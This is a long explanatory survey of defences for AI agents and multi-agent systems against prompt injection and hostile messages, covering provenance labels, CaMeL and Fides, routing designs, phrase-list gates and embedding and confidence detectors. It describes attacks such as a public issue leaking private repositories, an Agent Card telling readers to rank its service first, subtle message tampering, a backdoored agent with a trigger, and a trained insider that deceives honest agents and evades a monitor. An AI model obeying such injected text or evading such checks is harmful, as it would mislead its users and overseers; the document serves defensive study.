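Maintainers of public software have this problem with bug reports. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends sorting incoming reports with an agent called Repo Assist, whose minimum is lowered to "unapproved". According to the guide, the agent sees all incoming content, but its table shows that this setting still hides reports from people with no previous connection to the project. Lowering the minimum further would admit those reports along with any attacks in them. GitHub compensates by limiting Repo Assist mainly to adding labels and comments, and recommends a higher minimum for agents that change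 code.

The danger of letting agents read strangers' issues became clear in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes how researchers at Noma Security found that an outsider could obtain data from private repositories by posting a single issue in a public one. GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories. The system also records which data is secret, but it doesn't yet use those records to block transfers.

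Attackers can also take over trusted accounts. Anything posted from a maintainer's hijacked account counts as approved, and an email from a supplier's hacked mailbox would pass the check on the sender's address. PIPES would admit a false account number from that mailbox if the agent expected payment details and no higher-trust source contradicted them. Giving PIPES access to the firm's record of the old account would help it flag the false number, but it would also flag a supplier that really had changed banks.

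The labels also have to be correct. Villa and Tan compared six models' labels with those of a human expert on 20 pages. The expert agreed with more than 93% of the elements that each model admitted. GPT-5.4 nano had the highest agreement, at 98.7%, but also hid 17% of the elements the expert would have kept. These averages count all elements equally, although wrongly enabling a payment button could do far more damage than wrongly enabling a menu link.

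### Limiting what admitted text can cause

A filter has to let in some text that nobody can confirm is safe. CaMeL and Fides, two designs from 2025, treat such text as possibly hostile and limit what it can make the agent do.

CaMeL separates untrusted content from the part of the system that plans tool calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents like this, where a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the invoice summary, the plan might be to search the mailbox, extract the total from each invoice and write the summary. A hostile email could then change a total but couldn't add a payment to the plan. This works less well when each step depends on what the agent has just read. Villa and Tan argue that the approach doesn't carry over directly to web browsing, where the same click command might post a comment on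 one page and reset a password on another.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Fides, which applies the low-water-mark rule to the context window. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the whole context counts as untrusted, and Fides blocks consequential actions such as payments.

To keep more tools available, Fides stores untrusted results outside the context window and gives the agent only a name for each. The agent can pass a stored email to another tool without reading it, or have a separate language model with no tools answer a question about it. If that model can answer only yes or no, the email can have very little influence on the agent.

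The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injections, while Fides with its policy checks fell for none. (The benchmark counted three, but Costa and colleagues judged them harmless or wrongly scored.) The labels were close to ideal, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. Even so, the checks cost many completed tasks when there was no attack:

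| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | Fides with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these losses are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file blocks the payment. Others happened because GPT-4o handled the stored results badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably lose even fewer tasks.

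Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that blocking tools can prevent leaks. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. An injection then can't reveal anything to the attacker that the agent's plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection causes a single tool call, and it doesn't cover harmful actions other than leaks. If sending mail is one of the withdrawn tools, the agent also can't reply to an email after reading it.

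CaMeL and Fides do less to protect the content of the answer. Costa and colleagues note that an email could still make the separate model return an empty summary. A false invoice total could reach the bookkeeper the same way. A filter such as PIPES might catch that total if it conflicted with the purchase records.

Filtering can also help an agent under Fides keep access to its tools. In one of the Slack tasks, the agent requested a channel list it didn't need, and the untrusted text in the list restricted what the agent could do next. A filter that removed such unnecessary text before it reached the context window would have let the agent finish the task.

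## How messages are routed among agents

The filters described so far protect the context window of a single agent. Suppose the manufacturer splits the invoice work among four agents. A research agent looks up suppliers on the web, a mail agent reads the mailbox, a records agent manages the purchase records, and a planner decides what to pay. Most of what the planner reads comes from the other three, so its exposure to hostile text depends on how messages travel among the four agents.

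### Four arrangements and three places for a filter

A multi-agent system forms a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the first agent's messages can enter the second's context window. *ACIArena* (2026), a test of attacks that spread between agents, lets an attacker replace the message on an edge, so the next agent reads the attacker's version.

| Arrangement | Who decides what enters an agent's context | Where a filter can sit | Who a hostile message can reach |
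|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator, which assigns tasks and collects the replies | The coordinator | At the coordinator, which acts as the router and sees every message | The coordinator, then any agent it passes the message to |
| Fixed chain, in which each agent hands its output to the next | The developer, in advance | At the sender or receiver of each link | Every later agent |
| Shared board, where agents post and read | The reader, or the board's search rule | At the board, when an agent posts or reads, or at the reader | Anyone who reads the post, perhaps weeks later |
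| Open broadcast, in which every message goes to everyone | The senders, unless the receivers filter | At each receiver, or at the sender | Every agent at once |

Moltbook, the social network for agents, is in effect a very large shared board.

A filter at the sender can use the best record of where a message came from, because the sender's software can track what the agent has read. But if an injection has taken over the sending agent, the agent's judgement of its message can't be trusted, so separate software has to run the filter. A filter at the router applies one policy to all traffic and can compare messages from different agents, but a single mistake there can affect every agent.

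A filter at the receiver can account for what the receiver is about to do. The planner, which can pay invoices, could filter messages much more strictly than the research agent. But this repeats work, since a broadcast from one of 20 agents to the rest needs 19 separate checks.

A developer's diagram may also omit some edges. Any place where one agent can write and another can read, such as a shared folder, is an edge, even if no one planned it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents took unintended actions and communicated through shared channels.

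### Delivery by relevance

In large systems, agents can't read everything, so some routers deliver a message only to the agents it seems relevant to. Yu, Ding and Sato (2025), in *DynTaskMAS*, describe a system that keeps shared information in a common store. When an agent adds an update, a language model extracts tags for its subject matter. The system then compares these tags, ST(u), with the tags for each agent's current context, ST(a):

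relevance(u, a) = |ST(u) ∩ ST(a)| / |ST(u) ∪ ST(a)|

Every agent whose score exceeds a threshold receives the update. Suppose an update has the tags "supplier", "invoice" and "bank account", and the planner has the tags "supplier", "invoice", "payment" and "due date". The update and the planner share two of five distinct tags, so the score is 0.4. An update with a false account number would get the same tags as one with the true number, and so the same score.

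Agents can also search the store themselves. A search returns an item only if its access level is no higher than the agent's, which keeps confidential items away from agents without clearance. Protecting agents from hostile text requires the opposite restriction, the Biba model's "no read down" rule, which prevents an agent from reading items with a lower integrity level than its own.

Yu and colleagues tested the system's speed with every agent running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The system cut execution time by 21% to 33%, and a team of seven travel-planning agents finished in 3.7 seconds instead of 4.7. They didn't measure whether updates reached the right agents, and no test included a hostile message.

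Xu (2026), in *Mesh Memory Protocol*, moves the decision to the receiver. Each message has seven fields: focus, issue, intent, motivation, commitment, perspective and mood. For each field f, the receiver compares the vector of the new text, v_f, with a weighted average of its own stored memories, m_f, and calculates a drift:

δ_f = 1 − cos(m_f, v_f)

The receiver then averages the seven drifts, with weights that depend on its role. A compliance agent, for example, gives extra weight to commitment and focus. If every drift is below 0.10, the message is redundant. Otherwise the receiver accepts it when the average is at most 0.25, treats it with caution up to 0.50, and rejects it above that.

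When the receiver accepts a message, it stores its own version of what it understood rather than the message as it arrived. It links this version to the original and to the messages the original was based on.

Many agent memories instead store every message and filter only when the agent searches them, so a hostile message can remain in the store until it matches a query. With filtering on acceptance, a hostile message has only one chance to get through, but the receiver has to decide before it knows what it will need the information for. Any hostile content that gets through also stays in memory, rewritten in the receiver's own words.

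The links help with one kind of false confirmation, because an agent that receives a claim from another agent can check whether it descends from one of the receiver's own messages. The protocol also includes measures against fake agents and poisoned memories, but Xu did not test them against an attacker and leaves open what happens when attackers write messages to pass the thresholds. Drift is another similarity score, so an on-topic attack would probably pass. A message can also carry a free-form body, which the check ignores.

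The main evidence comes from three Claude agents that together produced 2,998 training texts at Xu's own one-person company. Two of them restarted partway through and resumed from their stored memories without rereading the conversation. There was no comparison with another system. The published thresholds don't fully describe the working filter. In one recorded exchange, the neural version of the filter accepted a message with a total drift of 0.61, which should have been rejected under those thresholds.

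### Agents that describe themselves

A coordinator often decides which agent gets a task by reading short descriptions that the agents' developers wrote. These descriptions are untrusted content that enters the coordinator's context window. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes a related attack, in which a web page or file that one agent reads manipulates the information the system uses for coordination. The attack succeeded even when earlier attacks failed against the same models.

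A2A, a standard that Google released in April 2025, lets organisations publish descriptions of their agents, called Agent Cards, at a fixed web address. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis service, and its marketing text included an instruction to make the service the reader's top recommendation. A card can carry a digital signature, which proves who published it but not that its claims are true.

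A separate language model can screen the cards before the coordinator reads them. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46% of the harmless ones. Suspicious cards are hard to tell from harmless ones because the researchers count unsupported boasts, such as "industry-leading", as ranking manipulation, and many honest companies make them.

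### Routing on measured performance

Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, remove the descriptions from the decision altogether. Their router, ANTAP, works from each agent's test results:

1. In a trusted environment, every agent answers the same 1,000 benchmark questions. It scores +1 on a question if it answers correctly and makes no unauthorised tool call, and −1 otherwise.
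2. An embedding model turns each question into a vector of 768 numbers. A regression then finds, for each agent, the weights that best predict its scores from these vectors.
3. When a new request arrives, the router embeds it, uses the weights to predict how well each agent would do, and sends the request to the agent with the highest prediction.

If Q holds the question vectors, one per row, and Y holds the scores, with one row per agent, the weights are

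W = Y (QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Q

and the predictions for a request with vector z are s = Wz. The constant λ, set to 1, keeps the weights from fitting the benchmark too closely. The descriptions appear nowhere in this calculation, so nothing written in them can change the result.

The researchers tested a team of four harmless agents and one hostile one. They compared ANTAP with EmbedLLM, another router based on learned vectors, and with a language model that reads the descriptions. The table shows the share of requests that went to the hostile agent:

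| Attack | ANTAP | EmbedLLM | Router that reads descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile description, general knowledge questions | 0.2% | 5.8% | 75.3% |
| Hostile description, reasoning questions | 0.4% | 0.9% | 67.3% |
| Agent with a hidden trigger, five versions | 0.3–2.4% | 12–21% | 73–79% |

ANTAP's results in the first two rows were almost guaranteed, because the researchers gave the hostile agent a failing score on every benchmark question. EmbedLLM also did well in those rows, so most of the benefit probably comes from ignoring the descriptions. The router that read them had only 3 billion parameters, and a larger one might have been harder to mislead.

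In the third row, the hostile agent had a clean description and behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared in the request. Half of the benchmark questions contained the trigger, so ANTAP could learn from the agent's misbehaviour. Without those questions, ANTAP still chose the agent at most 4.6% of the time, but mainly because the agent answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with about 71% for the best harmless agent. ANTAP would probably choose a competent hostile agent often if the benchmark didn't contain its trigger.

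ANTAP still uses the user's request to choose an agent, so an attacker who can change the request has some influence. In a test with harmful requests and no hostile agent, ANTAP sent 55% of the requests (65% according to the paper's text) to an agent that complied. Adding up to 16 words chosen to mislead the router raised this to at most 63%, while EmbedLLM's rate rose from 64% to over 86%. ANTAP is fairly hard to manipulate, but it wasn't good at this task even without the added words, perhaps because it had only 32 examples to learn from.

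The weights also describe an agent as it was when it was tested, and an outside company can later replace the model behind its agent. Choosing a capable agent doesn't make its messages safe either, because even the best research agent may read a hostile page and report its contents.

### Dropping one message from a committee

Some systems ask several specialist agents the same question and have another model, the integrator, combine their messages into an answer. One misleading message can make the answer wrong, but dropping whichever message disagrees with the rest would sometimes remove the only correct one.

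Xue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRoute-MAS*, built a router that either keeps all the messages or drops one. It doesn't know the right answer. For each message it estimates p_harm, the probability that removing the message would correct a wrong answer, and p_help, the probability that removing it would spoil a right one. It then calculates

U = p_harm − 2 × p_help

The router can drop only the message with the highest U, and does so only if U passes a threshold. The threshold is higher when no other message shares its answer or line of reasoning, to protect minority views.

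In a first test on stored results for 5,328 committees answering science and mathematics questions, the router raised accuracy from 74.9% to 76.7%. It corrected 164 answers and made 68 correct ones wrong. Dropping the least confident agent's message raised accuracy about as much but made 112 correct answers wrong. Even dropping messages at random raised accuracy by 0.9 points, so some of the gain didn't depend on which messages were dropped. One of the five question sets accounted for 88 of the 96 net corrections. Removing the protection for minority views increased the gain over keeping every message from 1.8 to 2.4 points.

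Xue and colleagues then reran 458 of the committees, each five times with all the messages and five times without the one selected for removal. Accuracy was 0.09 points lower without that message. When the results were weighted to represent the full set of committees, accuracy was 0.94 points higher without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.31 to +3.50. Of 88 messages that had helped or harmed in the stored results, only 13 had the same effect in most of the new runs. Xue and colleagues can't separate random variation from the effect of using a different host for the model. Under their own rule for deciding whether to use the router, they would keep every message.

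None of the misleading messages came from an attacker. An attacker would be harder to deal with, because the router's inputs include each message's text and its author's stated confidence, and a hostile agent controls both in its own messages. The protection for minority views would also protect a lone attacker. If two hostile agents worked together, the router could remove only one of their messages.

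### How a message loses its label

A hostile page can reach the planner at second hand even when every provenance label is correct:

1. A web page falsely states that a supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The system labels the page as untrusted.
2. The research agent reads the page and sends the planner a summary, which includes the new number.
3. The planner receives a relevant message with no suspicious instructions, and the message really does come from the research agent, a trusted colleague.

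The label described the page, but the planner's filter checks the sender of the message. The research agent's summary is accurate, but rewording the page may have removed evidence that a classifier could have used, such as hidden text.

The usual remedy extends the low-water-mark rule from agents to their messages, so that a message inherits the lowest trust level among its inputs. If I is the trust level, the rule for a message m is

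I(m) = min { I(x) : x was in the sender's context window when it wrote m }

Under Costa and colleagues' two levels, trusted and untrusted, a single untrusted input makes the whole message untrusted. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across many requests, applies this rule to both summaries and decisions. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. If an agent writes "go ahead" only because of what the email said, that message is also untrusted, even though it contains nothing from the email.

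The rule has to cover everything in the context window because a language model can draw on any of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that tracking labels through a model is unsolved, so for now a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. The paper suggests graded labels that would estimate how much of each source remains in the output. Software outside the agent has to attach any label, because otherwise a hijacked agent could mark its own messages as trusted.

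### When nearly everything is untrusted

Inheritance stops the false account number from passing as a colleague's own knowledge, but the labels soon become much less useful. *APPA* (2026) proves that under such a rule, reading more can never raise an agent's trust level. If an agent reads 20 messages and each has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted, the agent has a 12% chance of remaining trusted.

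Untrusted status spreads between agents through their messages. The research agent becomes untrusted when it opens its first web page. The planner becomes untrusted when it reads the research agent's first report, and the records agent becomes untrusted when the planner next sends it a message. If the system blocks payments by untrusted agents, the planner can no longer make payments.

Gregory and colleagues simulated how quickly restrictive labels spread in different arrangements of agents. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted content spread in the same way. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among five agents, and measured the share of calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one. When four of a task's calls introduced such a label, this share was about 5 percentage points higher in a system with a central coordinator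 than in the ideal network for the task, and about 3 points higher in a ring. A system in which every agent could write directly to every other matched the ideal.

The coordinator did badly because it relayed messages between the other agents, collecting their labels and passing them on. Direct connections avoid this only if each message goes just to the agent that needs it. Broadcasting every message over the same connections would spread every label to every agent. Direct connections also take more work to monitor, with 190 two-way links among 20 agents compared with 10 among five.

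Giving the risky tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread further, but no arrangement eliminated it. (The simulation didn't run any language models, so it shows how labels spread and not how much useful work the agents would lose.)

An agent can also slow the spread by passing a message on without reading it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this as the advantage of designs such as Fides and CaMeL, which keep untrusted text out of the planner's context window. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a second agent reads the untrusted material and writes a message, which the main agent passes to a sending tool without reading it. The main agent keeps its trust level, and the tool checks the recipient and the contents. The second agent can also use its own tools, but what it has read restricts how it can use them.

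This works for forwarding a message but not for acting on what it says. To decide whether to use the new account number, the planner has to read the message or rely on something that has. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels, which they leave to future work. Any such procedure becomes a target, because an attacker who gets a false claim through it also gets a trusted label for that claim. *APPA* limits this risk by capping the trust that a procedure can assign to a source, but a label that is too high can still let hostile text pass a check.

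## Screening the messages that agents send each other

A web page that hijacks the manufacturer's research agent can make it repeat a hostile instruction to other agents, and every agent that obeys can pass the instruction on. Inherited provenance labels limit what such a message can cause, but they soon mark nearly everything as untrusted, so developers also screen the content of the messages.

### How an attack spreads

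Hostile text can enter a group of agents through a user's message, a tool result, a hijacked agent or a tampered connection. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) point out in *MESA* that it then spreads the same way from any of these sources, because legitimate agents read, reword and forward it.

One misled agent can change a team's final output. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker altered only the messages that reached one agent in a small team. The researchers tested two software frameworks, four arrangements of agents, four sets of tasks and two attack goals, and in every combination the team's final output did what the attacker wanted in more than 40% of cases. When the goal was to insert a function into a program to scan the user's files, the rate was between 73.1% and 98.5%. The other agents probably accepted the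 function because it didn't interfere with the rest of the program.

A small calculation shows how good a filter has to be. Suppose each compromised agent writes to 5 others, each agent that reads the message follows it with probability 0.6, and the filter misses half of all hostile messages. Each compromised agent then compromises on average

R = 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5

others. The attack grows by half at every step, and the tenth step adds about 58 agents on average. If the filter misses only 20%, R is 0.6, and the attack dies out after compromising 2.5 agents on average, including the first. The dividing line is R = 1, which here means a miss rate of one in three. Limiting each agent to two recipients would also bring R down to 0.6, even with the weaker filter. (Real groups are finite, so growth slows once most agents have already received the message.)

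This calculation assumes that the filter makes a fresh, independent decision about each message. But a deterministic filter gives the same text the same verdict every time, so a message that passes once passes everywhere. With a 20% miss rate, 80% of attacks never leave the first agent, and the other 20% spread as if there were no filter, with R = 3. The table shows the average number of agents newly compromised at each step:

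| Step | Independent verdicts, 20% missed | Same verdict every time, 20% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 48.6 |

These two filters both catch 80%, so a test on single messages could not distinguish them. An attacker who can try several wordings needs only one that passes, and on a shared board such as Moltbook, that one post could reach every agent that reads it.

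When agents reword a message as they forward it, the filter classifies each new version. This gives it more chances to catch an attack, unless the rewording has removed the signs it detects. Using different classifiers for different agents would help to the extent that the classifiers make different mistakes.

### One phrase list at six points

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, put the same deterministic gate at six points in a team of agents. A planner divides a question among three workers, who can use a tool and a shared memory. A final model then combines their answers. At each point, the gate compares every sentence s of the text t with a list B of 20 phrases typical of attacks:

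risk(t) = max cos( e(s), e(b) ), over all sentences s in t and phrases b in B

Here e(s) and e(b) are the embedding vectors of the sentence and the phrase. The gate blocks a text with a risk of 0.60 or more. Between 0.42 and 0.60 it keeps only the first two sentences, and below 0.42 it passes the text unchanged. Padding an instruction with harmless sentences doesn't lower the score. Each check takes about 5 milliseconds and needs no call to a language model.

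The researchers ran each attack on 30 questions and counted it as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. This table shows how many of the 30 runs the gate blocked at each point:

| Position of the gate | Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to planner | Instruction in the user's prompt | 21 | 26 | 25 |
| Tool to worker | Instruction in a tool result | 30 | 30 | 30 |
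| Memory to worker | Instruction planted in memory | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Memory to worker | Harmless opening that drifts into an instruction | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Memory to worker | Invented record of the user's consent | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Worker to memory and checker | Altered subtask | not run | 23 | 15 |
| Worker to memory and checker | Order to all workers to agree | not run | 30 | 11 |

The gate between the planner and the workers blocked very little, and the gate before the final model blocked nothing.

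The number of blocked runs exaggerates the benefit, because most of these attacks failed anyway. Without the gates, the tool attack succeeded in only 2 of 150 runs across five models. The order to agree succeeded in 2 of 30 runs on each of the two open models, and the gates prevented both successes on Qwen but neither on Llama. The large gains came from the entrance gate, which cut attack success from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama. That gate checks the user's own prompt, so those gains are weak evidence about screening messages between agents.

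Other defences can also stop attacks before the gates do. Without the gates, none of 90 tool and memory attacks succeeded against GPT-5, but Microsoft Azure, which hosted the model, had stopped 54 of them with its content filter. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend recording which layer stopped each attack. A developer who moved the agents to another host would lose that filter, perhaps without knowing how many attacks it had been stopping.

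The gate did almost nothing against an attacker who knew the phrase list and reworded the instruction to avoid it. The attack success rate stayed at 67% on GPT-5 and 57% on Llama, and fell only from 63% to 60% on Qwen. All six gates use the same list, so a sentence that passes one will pass the others unless an agent changes it on the way. The researchers prove that the gate's verdict on a text doesn't depend on the agents' model, and they consider this a strength because the protection stays the same when the model changes. But it also means that an attacker faces the same gate whichever model the agents use. A language model used as a classifier at the entrance stopped all the reworded attacks on the two open models, although 43% still succeeded on GPT-5.

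Shortening suspicious text was also unreliable, because an instruction in the first two sentences remains. At the entrance, the shortened prompts were safe in 77% of cases on GPT-5, 51% on Qwen and 41% on Llama.

### Choosing which channels to guard

A better classifier costs more to run, and checking every message may be too slow or raise too many false alarms. MESA ranks the channels between agents by how much damage false information on each would do, so that a developer can guard the most important ones first. It needs no examples of attacks. The score combines eight measurements of each channel:

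- Three measure how much the network depends on the channel: the share of shortest routes that use it, how long the detour would be without it, and whether any detour exists.
- Three measure how many connections the sender and receiver have. More connections lower the score, because agents with several sources can compare them.
- Two come from trial runs on harmless tasks. They measure how far accuracy falls when the channel is removed, and when filler replaces its messages.

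The score of a channel e is the plain average of its ranks:

MESA(e) = (1/8) Σ_f r_f(e)

Here r_f(e) is the channel's rank on measurement f, scaled from 0 to 1 and reversed where a high value means less risk. A yes-or-no measurement counts as 0 or 1. In the invoice team, the channel from the records agent to the planner would probably rank high, because the planner has no other source for the account number on file.

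The main test used a customer-service team whose five agents each knew different facts about a refund or repair. A language model replaced the messages on one channel at a time with false but relevant information. The most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. The top 10% in the MESA ranking accounted for 33.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random choice and 39.6% for the best choice in hindsight. Ranking channels by the six network measurements alone captured 16.9%, so nearly all the improvement over random choice came from adding the trial runs.

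The researchers then put a detector on the chosen channels. It checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports the claims in a message and, if not, replaces the message with a neutral placeholder.

| Channels guarded | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Guarding a fifth of the channels was almost as effective as guarding all of them, and it interfered less with normal work. But two-thirds of the attacks succeeded even with the detector on every channel, so the detector is the weak part of the system and a better ranking of channels can't help much.

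An attacker who learns which channels have detectors can use the others. In three sparsely connected arrangements, the defender guarded two channels and the attacker corrupted three. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker knew only the ranking of the channels, and 58.3% when the attacker also knew which ones were guarded. Drawing the two guarded channels at random from the top four before each run lowered the higher rate only to 47.8% and raised the lower one slightly, to 12.8%.

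Li, Domico and colleagues found that false information did the most harm when it came from internal agents such as the supervisor, but an attacker would need to break into the system to use those channels. Among the channels that are easier to reach, messages from the database agent did more harm than those from the agent that talked to customers, because the other agents treated database reports as facts. An attacker who can edit a customer record may therefore do more damage than one who can only write to customer service.

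### Hostile messages that resemble honest ones

G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN turn each agent's message into an embedding, combine it with the embeddings of neighbouring agents' messages, and remove messages that look unusual. They don't need a list of attack phrases. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) explains why this method catches crude attackers but misses careful ones.

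Suppose the detector gives a message a score and accepts it if the score is at least 0. Every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings. A hostile message at distance d from the nearest honest one then scores at least γ − L × d, so the detector must accept it whenever

d ≤ γ / L

A detector trained on crude attacks, which lie far from honest messages, can learn a large γ and so accept a wide zone around them. (The zone widens only if L doesn't grow as fast as γ, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.)

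The researchers tested three attacks of this kind on groups of agents answering questions together. In the first, the hostile agent shifted its position gradually over several rounds. In the second, it sent a long, ordinary-looking message that included a short push towards the wrong answer. In the third, it encouraged the honest agents to disagree, so that their messages no longer formed a tight cluster.

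In the first two attacks, the average cosine distance between hostile and honest messages was 0.176 and 0.156, compared with 0.236 for a crude attack. Messages from honest agents that favoured different answers were 0.152 and 0.162 apart. By this measure, hostile messages differ from honest ones about as much as honest agents' messages differ when they disagree, so a filter that removes outliers may remove the only agent with the right answer.

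As an alternative, Zhang, Zheng and Chen use the confidence with which a model chose its words. At each token, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every possible next token v. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

is high when the model is unsure. The defence averages the highest entropies in a message, and either withholds messages with high uncertainty or attaches a confidence score for the receiver to consider. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B agents on general-knowledge questions:

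| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Crude attack | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Gradual shift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Short push | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Sown disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

The confidence-based defence recovered almost all of the loss from the gradual attack but less than half of the loss from the other two subtle attacks. Both embedding-based defences made the short push more effective than with no defence. Averaged over the three subtle attacks, the confidence-based defence did best in all nine combinations of model and task, although G-Safeguard came close on school mathematics with Qwen3-4B (89.3% compared with 90.5%).

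The confidence signal becomes less reliable as the agents talk, because honest agents begin to repeat the attacker's claims. Its score for identifying the hostile agent fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, while the embedding signal's score fell from 0.60 to 0.50. A score of 0.5 is apparently equivalent to guessing. When the defence withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the confidence signal still scored 0.75 in the third round, so a filter should act before the first exchange if it can.

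The signals faded fastest when every agent could write to every other. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time in that setup and 18% in a chain. Li, Domico and colleagues found the reverse, with average success of about 35% in a chain and 10% in a fully connected group, probably because they corrupted one channel at a time and the receiver could compare the false message with others. Adding connections therefore protects a team against one tampered channel but lets a hijacked agent mislead more agents at once.

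Confidence is a limited signal even in the first round. The defender needs the model's token probabilities, which an outside company's agent may not supply, and can't rely on a hostile agent to report its own confidence honestly. None of the three attacks was designed to raise confidence, so they don't test the signal against one that is. If the research agent copies a false account number from a web page, it will probably do so with high confidence, since copying leaves little doubt about the next token.

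### Tampering that fits the sender and the task

A language model that reads each message can apply broader checks than an embedding allows. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether each message was consistent with its sender's usual character, was relevant to the task, and contained anything malicious or abnormal.

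The attacker intercepted messages between agents and altered them slightly over several rounds, keeping each one close to the original in meaning and style. Across three arrangements of agents and six sets of tasks, the attack reached its goal in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases. Its stealth score, apparently the percentage of messages that the defender passed, was between 67.5 and 82.6. The older attack by He and colleagues, which openly tries to persuade the receiver, had a stealth score between 29.6 and 48.5 when it aimed at a chosen behaviour. The defender was therefore of some use against open persuasion but missed most of the subtle changes.

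All three checks compare a message with something the attacker can imitate. If someone changes one digit of the account number in a message from the records agent, the message still sounds like that agent, concerns the invoice and contains nothing alarming. A digital signature would expose the change without any judgement about content, because the altered text would no longer match the signature. Signatures should stop all attacks of this kind as long as the signing keys stay secret.

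If the stealth score is a pass rate, tampering in every round is also risky for the attacker. At 75% per message, four altered messages would all pass only about 32% of the time. A system that investigates a channel after a single flag could take advantage of this, provided honest messages are rarely flagged.

### An insider who argues well

A hostile agent that is a legitimate member of the team can sign its own messages. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent to mislead three honest agents in a debate. They trained a model on records of earlier debates to imitate the honest agents. The hostile agent practised on this model and used it to choose the most persuasive message at each turn. It learned to present plausible derivations, sound certain, and claim that the group already agreed.

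The insider lowered the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4% across 400 difficult multiple-choice questions, each debated three times. The strongest earlier attack lowered it to 42.8%. One of the three honest agents had a prompt that made it suggestible, so a more sceptical group might have done better.

A language model monitor that read the full debate identified the insider in 13.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for the strongest earlier attack. The same monitor wrongly accused an agent in 20.5% of debates without an attacker. A developer who removed whichever agent the monitor accused would often remove an honest one.

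Ju and colleagues also tested three existing defences that limit which messages influence an agent. In SAC, each receiver filters incoming messages by their meaning. W-MSR discards outlying values, and CP-WBFT restricts communication based on confidence.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% |
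| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Receiver-side filtering recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. In a second test, agents at different positions on a line had to agree on one place to meet. When there was no attacker, SAC lowered their success rate from 45.8% to 25.1%, so it blocked useful messages. With the insider present, the rate was 13.7% with SAC and 14.0% without it, so the filter gave no measurable protection. The weak result for CP-WBFT suggests that confidence is much less useful against an insider trained to persuade than it was against the attacks in Zhang, Zheng and Chen, although the defences and tasks differ.

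The defense in the last row of the table changes the agents themselves. The researchers collected debates in which the insider had attacked the honest agents, and trained those agents to prefer replies that matched their answers without an attack. Accuracy under attack was then almost the same as in undefended debates without an attacker. The training also worked against the strongest earlier attack, where accuracy was 68.1%. However, nobody retrained the insider against the hardened agents. Training an agent to keep its answer could also make it ignore good corrections, although there is no sign of that here, since the training raised accuracy in debates without an attack.

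### Rewriting messages into fixed fields

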